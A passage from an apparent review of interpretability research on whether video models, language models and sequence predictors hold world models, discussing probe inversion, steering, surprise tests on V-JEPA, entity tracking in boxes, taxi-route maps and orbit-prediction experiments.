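If a network drops whatever prediction doesn't require, a harder prediction task should make it keep more. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extends causal states to systems that receive inputs. Two histories belong to the same causal state only if they lead to the same predicted outputs for every possible series of future inputs. Allowing more inputs can split a causal state but never merge two.

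One example is a device that outputs 1 only if its current and previous inputs are both 0. If the input is always 1, the output is always 0, so a predictor has nothing to remember. If the inputs are random, the predictor has to store the last input.

Brodjian and colleagues rendered each frame of the disc world from a different viewpoint, which they gave the network as input. The network had to process the current frame before it received the viewpoint for the next one. The step that predicted the next frame could read only the activations from the step just before it, so those activations had to contain enough information to draw the discs from any side.

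| Training in the 8-ray world | Probe inversion | Gradient steering |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Unknown viewpoint, prediction can read the whole history | −0.79 | −0.61 |
| Unknown viewpoint, prediction can read only the previous step | +0.55 | +0.42 |

The last row meets the researchers' standard for success, with fidelities of 0.41 and 0.37. The middle row shows that changing viewpoints alone aren't enough. A network that can look back at every frame after it receives the viewpoint doesn't need to prepare a general summary in advance.

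The comparison doesn't include a network that has a fixed viewpoint and a prediction step that can read only the previous step, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the unknown viewpoint and how much from forcing all the information through one place. The gain was also much smaller with 128 rays, where probe inversion rose from −0.02 to +0.20, still well short of success.

An agent's future actions are inputs too, so if the theory is right, training a world model to predict the results of many possible actions should make its state easier to edit. Brodjian and colleagues didn't test this. Their worlds are tiny, every network is an eight-layer transformer, and they scored only the next prediction. Real video is much richer, and other architectures may store the past differently.

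### Could better probes have worked?

A failed edit may also be the fault of the way the researcher fitted the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear probe, which chooses the weights with the smallest squared error. Along each independent direction in the activations, the weight is

*w* = covariance with the target / (variance + penalty),

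and the penalty is zero in ordinary least squares. Suppose that one direction varies a lot, with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2, while another hardly varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty their weights are 0.5 and 10, so an edit along the probe mostly changes the direction that hardly varies. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights become 0.49 and 0.01.

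Penalizing the probe can make a large difference to how well edits work. Emneby and colleagues probed the language model Llama-2-7B for people's years of birth, then tried to change the decade it predicted. Edits along the unpenalized probe left the error at 13.7, the same as with no edit, while edits along the best penalized probe lowered it to 7.1. In a small transformer, the unpenalized probe decoded far more accurately than the penalized one, even on new data, but edits along it did almost nothing.

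Brodjian and colleagues used ordinary least squares for the discs' positions and velocities, so this problem may have contributed to their failed edits, but it probably isn't the main cause. They also steered along the directions in which the activations actually shift when a disc moves, which avoids dividing by small variances, and the best result was −0.02. And their least-squares probes did work on the network that had to prepare for unknown viewpoints. A direct test would be to refit the original disc probes with a range of penalties and keep the probe whose edits work best.

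Other work confirms that a probe's accuracy doesn't determine where to edit the model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared two ways of finding directions that distinguish types of error in a medical language model. The two methods were about equally accurate, at 51.2% and 51.5%, but found clearly different directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed features that only the probe relied on, which changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

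Editing a model's activations can also work when reading them fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 72 combinations of tasks and language models. In ten of them, adding a direction to the activations made the model do the task, although passing its intermediate activations to its output layer didn't reveal the answer. Only three showed the opposite pattern. This method of reading is much more limited than a trained probe, so the answers may still have been decodable in another way.

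Editing methods also differ in how cleanly they work. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited the language model BERT as it filled in the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". They tried to change whether the model represented the subject, "boy", as singular or plural. Separately trained probes then measured completeness, which is how fully the edit changed the subject's represented number, and selectivity, which is how well it left the represented number of the other noun, "keys", unchanged. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit must do well on both to score well.

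In BERT's last layer, a linear editor had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72, for a reliability of 0.83. Editors that follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe reached only 0.51 to 0.55, mainly because they disturbed the other noun. But in the first nine of the twelve layers, the gradient editors were more reliable than the linear one. Someone who tries only one editor at one layer could easily conclude, wrongly, that a network doesn't use a variable.

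Canby and colleagues' scores depend on probe readings taken after an edit, and the disc world shows that these readings can be misleading. With probe inversion at full strength, the linear probe reads exactly the new position, but the predicted frame hardly changes. Edit Index and Edit Fidelity avoid this problem by scoring the prediction itself, but they require a simulator that can produce the correct answer for the edited world.

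## Physical variables inside video models

Real video has no simulator that can compute what would happen if the scene were changed, so researchers who study models of real video have mostly used a simpler test that psychologists developed for infants. They show a model two clips that match except that one contains an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears, and check whether the model predicts the impossible clip less accurately.

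### Surprise at impossible events

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this test to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. Its encoder turns video into activations. Its predictor learns to estimate the activations of parts of the video that the training procedure hides. After training, the researchers gave the predictor the first frames of a clip and compared its forecast with the encoding of what came next:

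surprise = ‖*p*(**r**(past)) − **r**(future)‖,

where **r** is the encoder, *p* is the predictor and the bars stand for the total absolute difference. This is the gap between the two sides of the equation for faithful dynamics, without any actions.

V-JEPA's surprise was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. The figures were 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other benchmarks where guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. The language models date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to current ones.

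The averages hide large differences between types of event. One version of V-JEPA did well when objects vanished or changed shape, but no better than untrained networks on collisions or on solid objects passing through each other. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model processes too few frames per second and that its training data contained few such interactions. These failures matter because a simulator has to model contact correctly to predict where objects go next.

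Bordes and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (2025), with photorealistic scenes, complex shadows and moving cameras. V-JEPA models have scored much lower on it. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su and colleagues plotted surprise frame by frame for two pairs of clips, one that every V-JEPA model they tested classified correctly and one that every model got wrong. In both pairs, the curves for the possible and impossible clips were very similar, so a little noise could change which clip had the higher average surprise.

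A model can also get the right answer because of something elsewhere in the picture. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation becomes visible and measured surprise only there. For a V-JEPA model trained on head-camera video from young children, accuracy on objects that should move continuously fell from about 80% over the whole picture to 54% at the violation. For a much larger V-JEPA model, it rose from about 68% to 73%. In a third model, the two measures disagreed on 28.7% of pairs, but that model was right less than half the time on either measure, so some disagreement is to be expected.

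Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found a more serious problem. They rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform, which should stop it, or an opening, which should let it through. For each scene, they rendered one version in which the sphere stopped at the height of the platform and another in which it kept falling. V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, received 12 frames and predicted the other 36. Its average error was higher for stopping in both scenes, even though stopping was the only physically possible outcome with the platform.

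Judging clips by surprise therefore gave the right answer over the opening but the wrong one on the platform. The researchers also fitted a single cut-off for calling a clip impossible. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one in which a sphere came to rest on the platform.

Both endings of a scene begin with the same 12 frames, so the model made one forecast, which the researchers compared with each ending. The forecast was closer to the ending where the sphere falls, even when a platform was in the way. This is evidence against a simulator with correct rules for solid objects, though the encoding of a resting sphere may also be further from the model's usual forecasts for reasons unrelated to physics. In another test, recolouring a whole clip lowered the error, although the objects moved the same way.

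### Generators that copy the nearest example

A video generator's predictions are easier to judge because researchers can see them. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang et al., 2025) tested generators on videos from a simple two-dimensional physics simulator. In unfamiliar cases, the generators imitated the closest training example.

If the training videos show balls moving at 1 or 2 units per step, a simulator that adds velocity to position will work equally well at 4 units per step, but a model that copies the nearest example will let the ball slow towards 2. Kang and colleagues also found that colour had the most influence on which examples the models imitated, followed by size, velocity and shape, whereas a simulator of motion would ignore colour. They concluded that larger models and more data alone won't be enough for video generators to discover physical laws.

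Generated videos are limited evidence of what a network represents about physics, so researchers also have to examine the network itself. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, report that leading generators still often violate basic physics, but they attribute part of the problem to the procedure that produces a video from a trained network. The network may therefore contain relevant information that its videos don't reflect. Convincing videos can also get the physics wrong. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, cite tests by Saman Motamed and colleagues in which a video's realism was only weakly related to its physical correctness.

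### A third of the way through the network

Joseph and colleagues studied three sizes of V-JEPA 2's encoder and the largest version of VideoMAE-v2. These encoders divide a clip into patches, small squares of the picture that span two frames. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over all patches and trained a linear probe to tell possible IntPhys clips from impossible ones.

In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose to roughly 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, at the same relative depth in all three model sizes. The researchers call this transition the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller versions didn't show it reliably.

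To find out which variables become readable there, the researchers rendered 392 clips of a single ball rolling in a straight line, with 8 directions, 7 speeds and 7 starting points. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers but its direction only from the transition onwards. Before the transition, information about direction was scattered and tied to particular places in the picture. Afterwards, probes could read direction from individual patches, and a probe trained on one half of the picture worked much better on the other half than it had before.

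Only some information becomes readable at the transition. Probes that detect shuffled frames improved at a similar depth, but probes for counting objects or classifying images didn't show the same jump.

The researchers then looked for the computation responsible. In transformers, components called attention heads pass information between patches. At the transition, some heads begin to concentrate on patches close together in space and time. The researchers blocked attention between nearby patches in these layers and measured the effect on three probes. Direction scores are R², the share of variation the probe explains.

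| Blocked attention | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible? | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby in space and time, smaller range | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The direction and plausibility readings both depend on local comparisons, while image classification hardly does. Blocking attention across time reduced the plausibility probe to near chance, although direction was still fairly readable. Blocking attention over a smaller range in both space and time made direction nearly unreadable, yet the plausibility probe stayed above chance. A readable direction is evidently neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for telling possible clips from impossible ones.

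### Turning the ball

Joseph and colleagues also tried to change the direction that the activations represent. They trained a probe for direction, removed the part of the activations it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe worked. In the layers around the transition, direction took up roughly 40 to 50 independent dimensions.

To steer the ball towards a chosen angle, they edited the activations *x* as follows:

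*x*\* = **V***c*\* + (*x* − **VV**ᵀ*x*).

The columns of **V** are the dimensions the probes use. The bracketed term is everything outside those dimensions, which stays unchanged. The researchers chose *c*\* so that the probes would output the target angle.

Edits based on one probe left an average error of more than 80°, about the same as no edit, while edits based on all the probes brought it below 0.5°. In a stricter test in the study's appendix, a separate probe trained on different clips read the edited activations. When the edits used 20 probes, the error fell from 82.9° to 11.9°.

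We would expect these results if the encoder stores direction many times. In the earlier example with three activations, changing *a* + *b* left another copy of the ball's position in *c*. Here, an edit has to change dozens of dimensions together.

But Joseph and colleagues checked their edits only with probes. They didn't run V-JEPA 2's predictor on the edited activations to see whether the ball's predicted path turned, so they showed that direction can be rewritten, but not that the model uses it. In the moving-disc world, a probe could read the new position exactly even though the predicted frame hardly changed.

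### Which findings count against a simulator?

Joseph and colleagues compared their findings with five things they would expect from a physics engine. The last column of this table gives the narrowest idea each finding counts against.

| Expectation | Finding | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The network derives acceleration from velocity | Acceleration is readable as early as velocity | One way of calculating acceleration |
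| Velocity has a horizontal and a vertical part | Speed and direction fit better | One choice of coordinates |
| Judgments of plausibility reuse direction | The two occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces | A plausibility signal that contains direction |
| A variable takes up few dimensions | Direction takes up dozens | Compact storage |
| Particular patches hold an object's motion | Many patches reveal direction | A separate slot for each object |

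The finding about acceleration is weak evidence even against staged calculation. If a ball is at positions 3, 5 and 8 in successive frames, its velocity goes from 2 to 3, so its acceleration is 1. But a single weighted sum of the positions, 3 − 2 × 5 + 8, also gives 1. Every accelerating ball in the researchers' clips also started from rest under a constant force, so its acceleration was proportional to its final speed, and a probe could read one from the other.

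A subspace is the set of dimensions that a group of probes uses. The average angles between the subspaces for motion and those for plausibility were 69° to 83°, where 90° would mean they were orthogonal, with no overlap. But subspaces chosen at random also overlap a little. With 1,024 activations, a random subspace of *k* dimensions captures on average *k*/1,024 of any other.

At layer 8, direction took up 136 dimensions, so the overlap with plausibility expected by chance was 13.3%. The measured overlap was 12.9%, or an angle of about 69°. Speed took up only 28 dimensions, so the angle expected by chance was about 81°, and the measured angle was 80.7°. Direction's angle to plausibility is therefore smaller than speed's because direction takes up more dimensions, not because it is more closely related to plausibility.

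This is good evidence that the plausibility probes don't read direction. However, a simulator could easily give the same result if it held the ball's velocity in one set of activations and the mismatch between the predicted and observed positions in another. Since a ball can vanish while rolling in any direction, the mismatch needn't depend on the velocity.

The results on compact storage and object slots are more informative, because hand-written engines usually store each object's velocity once, in a known place. An auditor would find these encoders harder to read than such an engine. But clips with a single ball are a poor test of slots, because they contain only one direction of motion to represent. In clips with several objects, probes for each object's motion improved at the same depth but explained well under half of the variation.

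The five findings don't rule out every possible simulator, because none of them concerns how a state changes. The encoders learned from videos with hidden patches. They receive all 16 frames of a clip at once and produce a description of them, and Joseph and colleagues never rolled them forward from one predicted state to the next. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about how the encoders represent motion they have already received, but it doesn't test whether they could predict how that motion continues. V-JEPA 2's predictor would be the place to test that, though the first result, from the falling sphere, is discouraging.

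The February 2026 preprint of *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* ended by favouring heuristic accounts of physical reasoning, one side of the debate about human physical judgment. Its abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 instead describes the representations as distributed, hierarchical and "brain-like". The later description fits the evidence better, since a distributed state can still be part of a simulator.

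### Encoders and generators compared

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) extended the probing to a generator. They compared the V-JEPA and VideoMAE families with LTX-Video, a diffusion model, which produces a video by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Each scene in IntPhys 2 has two possible clips and two impossible ones. They counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips scored as more plausible than both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six with random scores.

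Linear probes classified about half of the scenes correctly when applied to the best model in each family. A more powerful probe that can compare patches across time raised accuracy to 73.9% for the original VideoMAE and 66.0% for V-JEPA 2, but only reached 48.4% for LTX-Video. There were only 51 test scenes, so small differences mean little. The information was generally easiest to read in the middle and later layers, whereas in Joseph and colleagues' study it was easiest to read in the middle layers and became harder to read after them.

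Punzo and colleagues also trained the powerful probe on scrambled labels. Its scores fell to around chance, so it wasn't succeeding just because it was flexible enough to fit any labels. Shuffling a clip's frames lowered most scores, but for the newest model, V-JEPA 2.1, it made no difference to either the linear or the powerful probe on IntPhys 2. The information those two probes read therefore doesn't depend on the order of events, so it can hardly be a record of how an object moved.

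Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, reached a more favourable conclusion about diffusion models. These models normally make their own videos, so the researchers needed a way to obtain activations for a given clip. They ran generation backwards. At each step of generation, the network calculates a velocity *v*, the rate at which the noisy video *z* should change. Subtracting it leads back towards the noise:

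*z*ₖ = *z*ₖ₊₁ − Δ*t* × *v*(*z*ₖ₊₁, *t*ₖ₊₁),

where Δ*t* is the size of the step. They took 100 steps from each clip back to noise and trained linear probes on the activations along the way.

Probes on WAN, a 1.3-billion-parameter generator, had an average accuracy of 81.3% across all layers on IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.4% for probes on V-JEPA 2's large encoder. But averaging over all layers puts V-JEPA 2 at a disadvantage if probes on the first third of its layers are near chance. The probe on WAN's best layer reached 88.9%, which is within the range that Joseph and colleagues report for V-JEPA 2 after the transition.

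A diffusion model works on a compressed version of the video, and probes on this input were right only 50% of the time. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the network itself constructs the physical signal. A safer conclusion is that the network makes the signal readable, because the compressed video is its only source of information about the clip. Whatever distinguishes a possible clip from an impossible one must already be in that input, in a form that a linear probe can't use.

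The researchers also probed clips of a thrown ball from the simulated dataset that Kang and colleagues used. Probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting velocity with an R² of at least 0.88. These results support the claim that the models represent motion in a video they are given, which is narrower than the study's subtitle, that diffusion models "know more than they show". Generating motion that obeys physical laws is a different task, because the network must predict where the ball goes instead of measuring it.

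As with the discs, probes didn't work best at the most influential layers. In WAN, they worked best at layer 22 of 30. But when the researchers added noise to one layer at a time during generation, noise around layers 3 to 5 most reduced the finished video's plausibility, as measured by the probes. Noise in an early layer also disturbs every layer after it, so this result may reflect general damage more than where the model represents physics.

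Probe accuracy depended heavily on how the activations were obtained. With 20 backward steps instead of 100, it fell from 82% to 57%, even though WAN could still reproduce the original clip with only a mild loss of quality. An auditor who checked only the reproduced clip would not notice that the activations were misleading.

### Steering with a few directions

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) identifies a single direction that appears to control whether a small 12-layer VideoMAE model treats a clip as possible. Alam trained a probe for "impossible" at layer 5, scaled its weight vector to length 1 and added *α* times this vector to the activations. With *α* = 5, the probe classified every test clip as impossible, and with *α* = −5 it classified every one as possible.

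The arithmetic guarantees an effect of this kind. If the edit and the probe are at the same layer, the probe's score changes by

*w* · (*h* + *αw*/‖*w*‖) − *w* · *h* = *α*‖*w*‖,

so a large enough *α* always produces the desired answer. Alam also found that edits after layer 5 had no effect and concluded that the relevant representation is localized in layer 5 and earlier. But the probe that measured the effect was at layer 5, which later layers can't influence. The probes don't show a clear transition in this model either, since accuracy was 69.8% at the first layer and 70.1% at layer 5. A better test would be to see whether the edit changes the pixels that VideoMAE reconstructs.

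Steering along a few directions has also worked in Walrus, a transformer that Michael McCabe and colleagues trained on simulations of fluids and other continuous media instead of ordinary video. Joseph and colleagues report that changes along a few dimensions in its activations correspond to recognizable physical phenomena. They suggest that whether a network has compact variables depends on its training data and objective.

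That explanation is plausible, because simulation data consist of physical quantities, which a video model has to infer from pixels. But producing a recognizable phenomenon also requires less precision than setting a ball's direction to within a few degrees, and may need fewer dimensions for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to steer the same variable with the same precision in both kinds of model.

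## World state inside language models and other sequence predictors

Unlike a video, which shows where things are, a text usually mentions only what changes, so a language model may have to keep track of the rest to continue a story correctly. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for this tracking in BART and T5, two early language models. Their texts described beakers of coloured liquids and the rooms and objects of text adventure games. Probes recovered the states of individual beakers and objects, mainly because of the models' original training on ordinary text.

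### A map made of word statistics

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of each name. On places not used in training, the probe on the largest model reached an R² of 0.91. Similar probes reached 0.84 for the year a historical figure died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

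A probe could get a high score even if the model had no map and encoded only which country each place was in, because the probe could learn each country's position during fitting. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that placing every location at its country's average coordinates gives an R² of 0.96 to 0.97, higher than the R² for any of the models.

Barenholtz also ran the same probes on static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarize which other words a word tends to appear near. No network processes the name. In these vectors, for example, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and the names of western places are closer to "ucla". A second set had one vector per Wikipedia article, so different places called Paris had separate vectors.

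| Source of the probe's input | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Typical error | Year of death (R²) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The language model's map is clearly more precise and orders places within a country somewhat better. But much of the apparent geographic information was already available from word statistics. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the fitting, every probe did worse than always guessing the average coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark had left out single countries, and their probes placed them in roughly the right direction from other places but not in the right location.

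A language model can store the coordinates of Paris without any rule for updating them, because cities stay in place. Even a perfect map would therefore not be a simulator. Gurnee and Tegmark likewise describe such representations as ingredients of a world model, not a dynamic, causal world model. To test whether a language model updates a state, researchers need a text in which things change.

### Boxes whose contents change

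*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used texts that list the contents of seven boxes, give instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". A simulator would update its record of the boxes after each instruction, so the contents of every box would be available when it reached the final phrase.

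The researchers trained two kinds of probe on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the final word. The first predicted which box each object was in, and it was right less than 30% of the time for the objects in the text, with chance at about 12%. The second predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question, and its accuracy was close to 90%, with chance at about 50%. The model apparently works out the contents of one box when that box is named in the question.

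The model seems to combine all the relevant instructions for a box at once, rather than apply them in order, one layer after another. If it applied them in order, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they weren't.

Tang and colleagues then traced how the model carries out each type of instruction. For "put", attention heads in the early layers link the new object to its box. When the question names the box, heads in the middle layers find where in the text its objects appear, and heads in the later layers copy the objects' names from there into the answer.

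The model handles "remove" differently, by marking the removed object's name with a tag that makes the object a less likely answer for any box. When the researchers erased the tag from the object's name, the model listed the object again. Erasing the same information from the box number had no effect. This crude method never fails on the standard test, because each object there is in only one box. The researchers wrote three other kinds of text to check whether it fails where they expected it to.

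| Text | Correct result | CodeLlama-13B drops the object | Llama-3.1-70B drops the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | Box 3 still has the hat | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each have a pill; removes the one in Box 0 | Box 3 still has its pill | 56% | 27% |
| Removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | Box 0 has the peach | 62% | 1% |

The first text is a slightly unfair test, because a reader might assume the writer got the box number wrong. The second has only one sensible reading. Erasing the tag fixed 73% of CodeLlama's failures on the second text but only 24% on the third, where the model also has to get the order of the instructions right.

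This is unusually good evidence about a mechanism, because it predicted errors that nobody had looked for. However, it comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, and the larger one made far fewer of the errors. The models also had to answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can record the contents of each box in the text, so it has less to track internally.

Even a network that tracks a state perfectly may not do so step by step. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to report the order of a few objects after each of up to 100 shuffles. Many networks learned to combine neighbouring shuffles first, then pairs of pairs, and so on:

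*abcd* = (*ab*)(*cd*).

Combining the shuffles in groups gives the right answer because grouping them differently doesn't change their combined effect. It takes about seven rounds for 100 shuffles, while a simulator would take 100 steps. Other networks first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then found the rest by combining shuffles. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of the networks. Training a network on the odd-or-even question first made it more likely to use that method, and networks that didn't use it tended to do better on longer sequences.

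### Same state, same future

To use a probe, a researcher needs access to the network's activations and has to decide what to look for. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two tests that use only a model's predictions. The tests apply to deterministic finite automata, which are worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

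In this example, an agent starts at position 1 on a line of four positions and can move left (L) or right (R), but not past either end. The table shows which moves can follow each of three histories.

| History | Position | L | R | L, L | R, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| R, R, L | 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| R, R | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first two histories end at the same position, so exactly the same sequences of moves can follow them. The state-merging test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after both. The third history ends at a different position. The state-separating test checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible from one position but not the other, such as two moves to the right.

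The usual test, which checks whether a model's next move is legal, would miss a failure here. Both moves are legal at positions 2 and 3, so a model can't make an illegal move at either, even if it has lost track of the position. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Connect-4 in which each of the seven columns holds 1,000 discs. A model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

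### Directions in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to transformers trained on routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. This is the study behind the Manhattan model that Quanta Magazine described. The map has 4,580 intersections, and each training example consists of a start, a destination and a list of turns. The researchers trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

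The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn and let it continue. The last three columns show how often the network still completed a valid route.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Merging | Separating | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
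| Shortest, altered streets | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest-route network contains decodable information that it doesn't use consistently. A probe could identify the current intersection 91% of the time, but when two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination, the network usually allowed different continuations for each.

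The scores are somewhat harsh. The network "allows" a turn if it gives that turn a probability above 1%, and a pair of routes counts as a merging failure if the network allows even one continuation after one route but not the other. A turn given 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other can therefore cause a failure. The separating score shown is the share of true differences that the network finds, and training on shortest routes does little to make a network give any probability to legal but roundabout ones.

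The failures on detours are harder to dismiss. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the network trained on them had no practice at recovering from one, but a network with an accurate map wouldn't need practice. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% of its routes when half of its turns were replaced. It was also trained on far more data than the others, so we can't attribute its success to the variety of its routes alone.

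The network's map was still wrong. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street plan that its routes implied and found streets that pointed in impossible directions or would have to pass over other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The plan reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips alone don't explain the network's mistakes.

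The researchers also tested general language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but scored 0.21 for merging and 0.56 for separating. Models have improved a lot since, so these scores matter mainly as another example of good answers from an inconsistent model.

### Orbits without gravity

A physicist who knows the law of gravity can use it for more than predicting orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. The test trains an already trained model a little further on a small new task, then looks at how the model generalizes to see what it learns easily.

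On the line of four positions, the new task might label positions 1 and 4 as 0 and positions 2 and 3 as 1. A model that relies on position should give "R" and "R, R, L" the same answer even if it has seen only one of them in the new task. The researchers repeat this with many random assignments. They check that histories with the same position get the same answers, and that histories with different positions sometimes get different answers. On a line of five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 on the first check and 0.68 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a memory at every step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

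For the main experiment, they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which should be

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the star and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

The predicted forces were poor. The researchers used a formula-searching program to find the law that best described them, and it returned a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the forces were instead predicted by a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

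The choice of task may partly explain this failure. A planet's acceleration is the force divided by its own mass, or *Gm*₁/*r*², so the planet's mass cancels out and has almost no effect on its orbit. A network trained only on orbits doesn't need to represent that mass to predict them, and can hardly learn it from them. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by revealing two true force values for each test orbit. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and found a law, *m*₁/*eʳ*, that was still wrong but did get weaker with distance.

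The mass can't explain the network's poor predictions for our own solar system, because the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. This scaling removes the mass and leaves only the direction of the Sun and the distance to it.

In a small additional test, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were also poor. These models could have recited Newton's law, so they failed to recognize that it applied. Current models may well do better.

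### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of a few design choices. The first is how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It never fully learned how the bins were arranged. A linear probe on the trained network's symbols recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a smooth circular orbit came out as a scattered cloud of points. Without accurate distances, a network can't compute a force that depends on distance.

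Using fewer bins helped, and so did giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers. But with plain numbers, small errors built up over a rollout until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for errors. With the right amount of noise, networks that used plain numbers predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

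These changes improved the predictions, but a network that received 100 past positions still didn't represent force precisely. The last change was to let the network use only the two most recent positions. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line. The other terms can be calculated from the two positions, so an accurate network has to work out the acceleration.

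| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before anyone could explain them. Like the orrery described earlier, the Keplerian network captures the motion but not its cause. It also predicted orbits more accurately, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy alone would favour it.

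The reply shows convincingly that design choices affect which variables a network represents, but it doesn't overturn the original result. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, whereas the masses in the original data varied tenfold. A network can infer a star's mass only from changes in a planet's velocity, which take at least three positions to measure. A network limited to two positions would therefore fail on the original data unless it was also given the mass. Liu and colleagues also used probes to look for force, and didn't test whether their Newtonian network would learn new physics tasks more easily.

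### Heuristics or partial models

Vafa and colleagues take their results as evidence that networks learn separate heuristics for separate tasks. The different force laws for different samples and the tag that removes a pill from every box both fit this view. Vafa and colleagues also suggest that the heuristics mainly predict the next move. In Othello, their networks tended to treat two boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both.

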